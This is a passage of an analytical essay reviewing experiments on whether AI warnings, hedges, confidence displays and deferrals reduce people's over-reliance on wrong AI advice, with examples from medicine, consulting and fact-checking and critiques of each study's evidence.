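Blanchard and colleagues found that field studies of AI tools offered by organizations are rare, and the experiments above provide very little evidence about what happens over months. A hospital could test this by showing a general warning on half its wards and comparing how staff respond in the first week and the sixth month. It would need to record whether staff checked the advice and whether they followed it. It would also need to find out which advice was wrong, which for many patients means waiting for a biopsy or a return visit.

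## Do specific warnings and refusals work better?

A specific warning identifies the kinds of cases where a tool fails, or flags the current case as one of them. In experiments, specific warnings and deferrals have mostly worked better than general warnings, but some reduced one kind of mistake and left another as common as before.

### Telling people where the tool fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, recruited 225 people online to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Each person labeled 30 items. Some worked alone, some saw answers from an AI described as 90% accurate, and some saw the same answers with a note on ten of the items. Those ten were of types the AI usually got wrong, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks. A typical note read "the model is 20% accurate for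 this type of instance".

People who saw the notes beat people working alone by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. There was no significant difference on satellite images, probably because people already got about 90% right by themselves. But the notes did not significantly raise the overall score in any task compared with the AI's answers without notes. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

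If the notes worked by exposing errors, people should have done better on the ten items that carried them. The three tasks had six groups of such items, and people with notes did significantly better than people with the AI alone on only one, a pair of similar woodpeckers. The reviews are the most surprising case because each is either genuine or fake, so someone who knows that the AI is right 20% of the time can score about 80% by always choosing the opposite answer. Participants evidently didn't do this. A note about error rates may help mainly when the user can work out the right answer independently, which a dermatologist can do more often than a patient.

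Blanchard and colleagues cite this study as evidence that targeted cues are promising, and say that error-checking improved in all three tasks. This overstates the result, because error-checking improved for only one pair of birds.

Training is a broader way to teach people about a tool's limits. Blanchard and colleagues also list a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) at Boston Consulting Group, in which 758 consultants did realistic work with or without GPT-4. The researchers designed one task, recommending which of a company's brands to invest in, so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who used GPT-4 after a short training session. The training therefore increased the loss from using AI, which averaged 19 percentage points across the two AI groups.

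The training was mostly about how to write good prompts, so the study doesn't cleanly test the effect of teaching people where a tool fails. The training may have made the consultants more confident in answers they had worked harder to get. The result also comes from only one model, GPT-4. A task that was beyond it in 2023 is probably easy for current models, and a course on a tool's weaknesses will go out of date just as fast.

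### Uncertainty in the answer itself

A tool can also express doubt about a particular answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. One group saw answers with no hedges. In two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

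| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy by about nine points, a significant improvement. The smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be chance. An exploratory analysis (the last two rows) suggests that first-person hedges also cut over-reliance from 67% to 52% without increasing under-reliance, which few of the general warnings that researchers have tested did.

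The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. In effect, the hedges were general warnings that looked like specific ones. They seem to have worked partly by getting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported using their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. A hedge that replaces the word "Yes" at the start of an answer is also harder to skip than a line of small print under the chat box.

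Developers have a commercial reason to prefer impersonal hedges, the weaker wording. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again than people who saw plain answers (2.91 against 3.25 on a five-point scale), while impersonal hedges had no such effect.

Small differences in wording can matter a lot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on a model's answer when it began with various phrases.

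| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm entirely sure it's" | 92% |

A real difference of 28 points between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" is hard to believe. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so only the large gaps mean much. The 4% is far below the result in Kim's experiment, where people's final answers matched the AI's about 73% of the time after a first-person hedge, but the two studies measured different things. People in *Relying on the Unreliable* chose between using the answer and looking it up, while Kim's participants could look it up and then agree, which counted as agreement.

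A tool can also express uncertainty as a number. In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Without further help, they could not tell good advice from bad. They ended up with a wrong answer 46% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted a correct one, and corrected a wrong answer 42% of the time when the AI rightly contradicted it.

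Participants then answered a third time with one of six kinds of support. The group that saw the AI's confidence level became significantly more accurate (p = 0.004), while groups that answered reflective questions or gave feedback did not. Every group had a third attempt, so extra time to think is unlikely to explain the difference on its own. But each group had only 18 people, which makes the comparison between kinds of support unreliable.

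### Do people notice unfamiliar cases?

People wouldn't need a warning about unfamiliar inputs if they were more careful with them anyway. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people are more careful, using three datasets, but did not test a warning. Two datasets involved predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and the third involved guessing a person's profession from a short biography. Unfamiliar cases differed systematically from the training data, for example because the defendants were younger.

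For both sets of defendants, people agreed with the AI less often when the case was unfamiliar, and they also followed fewer of its wrong predictions. For professions, they agreed with it more often on unfamiliar cases, although ordinary people had better intuitions about professions than about defendants. People working with the AI occasionally did slightly better than the AI alone on unfamiliar defendants.

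*You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) also found that people relied on a model more when the data were unfamiliar. Telling them that the model might perform differently on different data reduced their over-reliance. Letting them see charts of the data and the model's performance did not seem to help.

Later work explains some of this inconsistency. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, studied people who adjust an AI's numerical predictions. Someone using a tool trained on houses with one to five bedrooms should correct its estimate much more for a twelve-bedroom house than for one within that range. Participants who saw a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases adjusted both too similarly. On average, their predictions were 143–176% further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind.

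The researchers then warned people when a value lay outside the range of the training data, which reduced this distance by 35%. An endorsement, which told people that the values were familiar, reduced it by 28%, and the two messages together reduced it by 49%. If people who see only one kind of case are off by 10 units, people who see both kinds are off by about 24 to 28, and the two messages would bring them most of the way back, to about 12 to 14.

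This is probably the best result for any specific warning, but the setting was favorable because a computer can easily check whether a number lies outside a range. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, the messages helped even when values were only slightly outside it. An unfamiliar skin disease in an ordinary photograph is much harder to detect, so a clinic could not count on the same warning appearing when it was needed.

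### When the system declines to answer

Designers of deferral systems usually assume that a person who receives a deferred case will decide as if there were no AI. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this assumption with 198 people who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Each person saw 80 images that the AI had deferred, and its predictions were right for exactly half of them. The researchers varied whether people were told that the AI had deferred and whether they saw its prediction.

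| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% correct | About 56% |
| "AI model deferred" | 61.9% correct | About 59% |

(The right-hand column is calculated from the averages the study reports.) The deferral notice raised accuracy by about three points, perhaps because people realized the image was difficult and looked more carefully. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy by about the same amount, even when the notice made clear that the prediction was unreliable.

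It may seem strange that a coin-flip prediction does harm, since it should help as often as it hurts. The reason is that people and the AI tended to find the same images difficult. When the AI was right, 70% of people's unaided answers already agreed with it, so there were few people left for its prediction to persuade. When it was wrong, only 45% agreed, and it had many more people to mislead. Without a deferral notice, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and an incorrect one lowered it by 8.7. Showing the prediction therefore helps only if the AI is right on more than

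8.7 ÷ (5.1 + 8.7) = 63%

of the deferred cases. On all the images that the system deferred in testing, it was right on 58%, so hiding the prediction was the better choice. People also followed the AI more when they were unsure of themselves, which is likely to be common on deferred cases.

Bondi and colleagues did not expect their result to hold for every task, and a study of clinicians later showed why. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI gave each patient separate scores for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD); a patient could have any combination of the three, or none. For half the clinicians, the system withheld the scores it identified as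 potentially harmful and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. About 11% of the withheld scores were correct, to imitate an imperfect detector.

The table covers the diseases for which the AI's score was potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld, with a notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
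| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores got rid of the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the missed ones, which may be the worse error for this condition. A clinician who saw high scores for pneumonia and heart failure, and no score for COPD, may have taken the blank as a sign that COPD was unlikely, or may have thought less about it. Everyone in this group had first had to tick a box confirming that a deferral did not mean the disease was absent, but one explanation at the start was evidently not enough.

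The camera study didn't have this problem because each image had only one question, so no other answers could draw attention away from it. A retinopathy test that gives no result is more like the camera study, while software that checks a chest X-ray for ten findings and withholds two is more like Jabbour's.

The rise in missed treatments was 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used AI decision support in practice and only 2 points among the 78 who had. Experience may teach people what a deferral means, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the comparison was exploratory. Clinicians always completed the cases without AI first, so fatigue could have contributed a little to the later errors. The study was an online survey that offered a $50 gift card, and the pressures of a real ward could make clinicians more or less likely to miss treatments.

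### Wrong advice and ignored alerts in practice

Medical training does not reliably protect people from wrong advice, even when there is a visible clue that the advice is wrong. In an earlier trial by Jabbour's group, published in *JAMA* in 2023, 457 clinicians diagnosed similar patients with help from AI models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw an image highlighting the part of the X-ray that had influenced the model, which was often irrelevant to the disease. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. This kind of clue is specific to the case, but interpreting it takes clinicians more work than understanding "the model defers to you."

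AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes studies in which nurses did not reliably recognize whether an AI's predictions were right or wrong. The article attributes their mistakes to a change in how they assessed patients, not to laziness or a decision to leave the work to the AI. If that is right, asking nurses to be more careful would achieve little, and accurately flagging doubtful predictions could help more.

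However, flags that appear too often have a poor record. For decades, hospital prescribing software has given doctors specific warnings about allergies and drug interactions. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, in a 2006 review in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of these overrides were correct, because the alert was irrelevant to the patient. But a doctor who rightly dismisses nineteen alerts may well dismiss the twentieth without reading it. Users could easily start dismissing AI flags unread too, because most flags from a detector of unfamiliar inputs are false alarms when such inputs are rare. None of the experiments above lasted long enough to show this.

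They also did not involve practicing lawyers or financial advisers. The consultants are the closest substitute, and their results are a reason to test any course on AI's limits before making it compulsory.

### Do people read an unflagged answer as safe?

The main objection to specific warnings is that they may make people careless about everything else. If a legal research tool marks three citations in a brief as doubtful, a busy lawyer may check those three and file the other forty unread. Whether this cancels the benefit depends on how many of the errors the tool catches. Let *d* be the share of wrong answers that it flags. Flags reduce the number of wrong answers people follow when

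*d* × (fall in over-reliance on flagged answers) > (1 − *d*) × (rise in over-reliance on unflagged answers)

Suppose people follow 60 of every 100 wrong answers without flags, and 40% of the wrong answers that carry a flag.

| Share of wrong answers flagged | Followed if people still trust 60% of unflagged wrong answers | Followed if they trust 80% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 46 | 52 |
| 27% | 55 | 69 |

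Good flags reduce mistakes even if people come to trust unflagged answers much more, but if the flags are poor, that extra trust leads to more mistakes than having no flags. The 27% is the share of unfamiliar skin and tissue images that the best existing detector caught in one difficult test, so the bottom row is plausible. The calculation leaves out correct answers flagged by mistake, which increase under-reliance.

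Labeling some false headlines can make people more willing to share the unlabeled ones. The clearest evidence comes from a study by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (*Management Science*, 2020), which asked people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some of the false headlines were labeled, people would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the unlabeled ones. At these rates, labels reduce the overall sharing of false headlines only if they cover more than about a third of them.

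There are hints of the same effect with AI. Cabrera and colleagues report that people relied more on the AI for items without a note when other items had one. On the reviews, the increase was about seven points, but it was not significant. The extra reliance was helpful there because the AI was right on 95% of those items. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. One of Kim's participants wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

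But Kim's results as a whole count against the objection. Over-reliance was 67% among people who saw only plain answers. For answers without a hedge, it was also 67% in the group with impersonal hedges, and 56% in the first-person group. Seeing some first-person hedges apparently made people more suspicious of the AI in general. But because the hedges were random, anyone who checked a few answers could have discovered that a plain answer was no safer than a hedged one. Users of a product with fairly accurate flags would learn that plain answers are safer, and they would be right to relax somewhat. They might relax more than the flags justify, but no experiment here measured that over months of use.

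Marking the safe answers as well as the doubtful ones may help. When Pennycook and colleagues also labeled true headlines as verified, people no longer shared more of the unlabeled false headlines than they had without any labels. The endorsements DiSorbo and colleagues tested worked similarly, and worked best alongside warnings. When both kinds of label are used, a missing label can mean "not checked" instead of "fine". But the developer has to check enough answers to endorse some of them, and a wrong endorsement would presumably be worse than no label.

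A language model's own caveats are a particularly bad guide to which answers are safe. In Okumura's experiment with business statistics, the academic answers were cautious about causal claims, but only 1 of 200 answers kept that caution when the user asked for a concrete recommendation or reasons to support one. A manager who had seen the careful answers and took a missing caveat to mean that the evidence was now strong enough would almost always be wrong.
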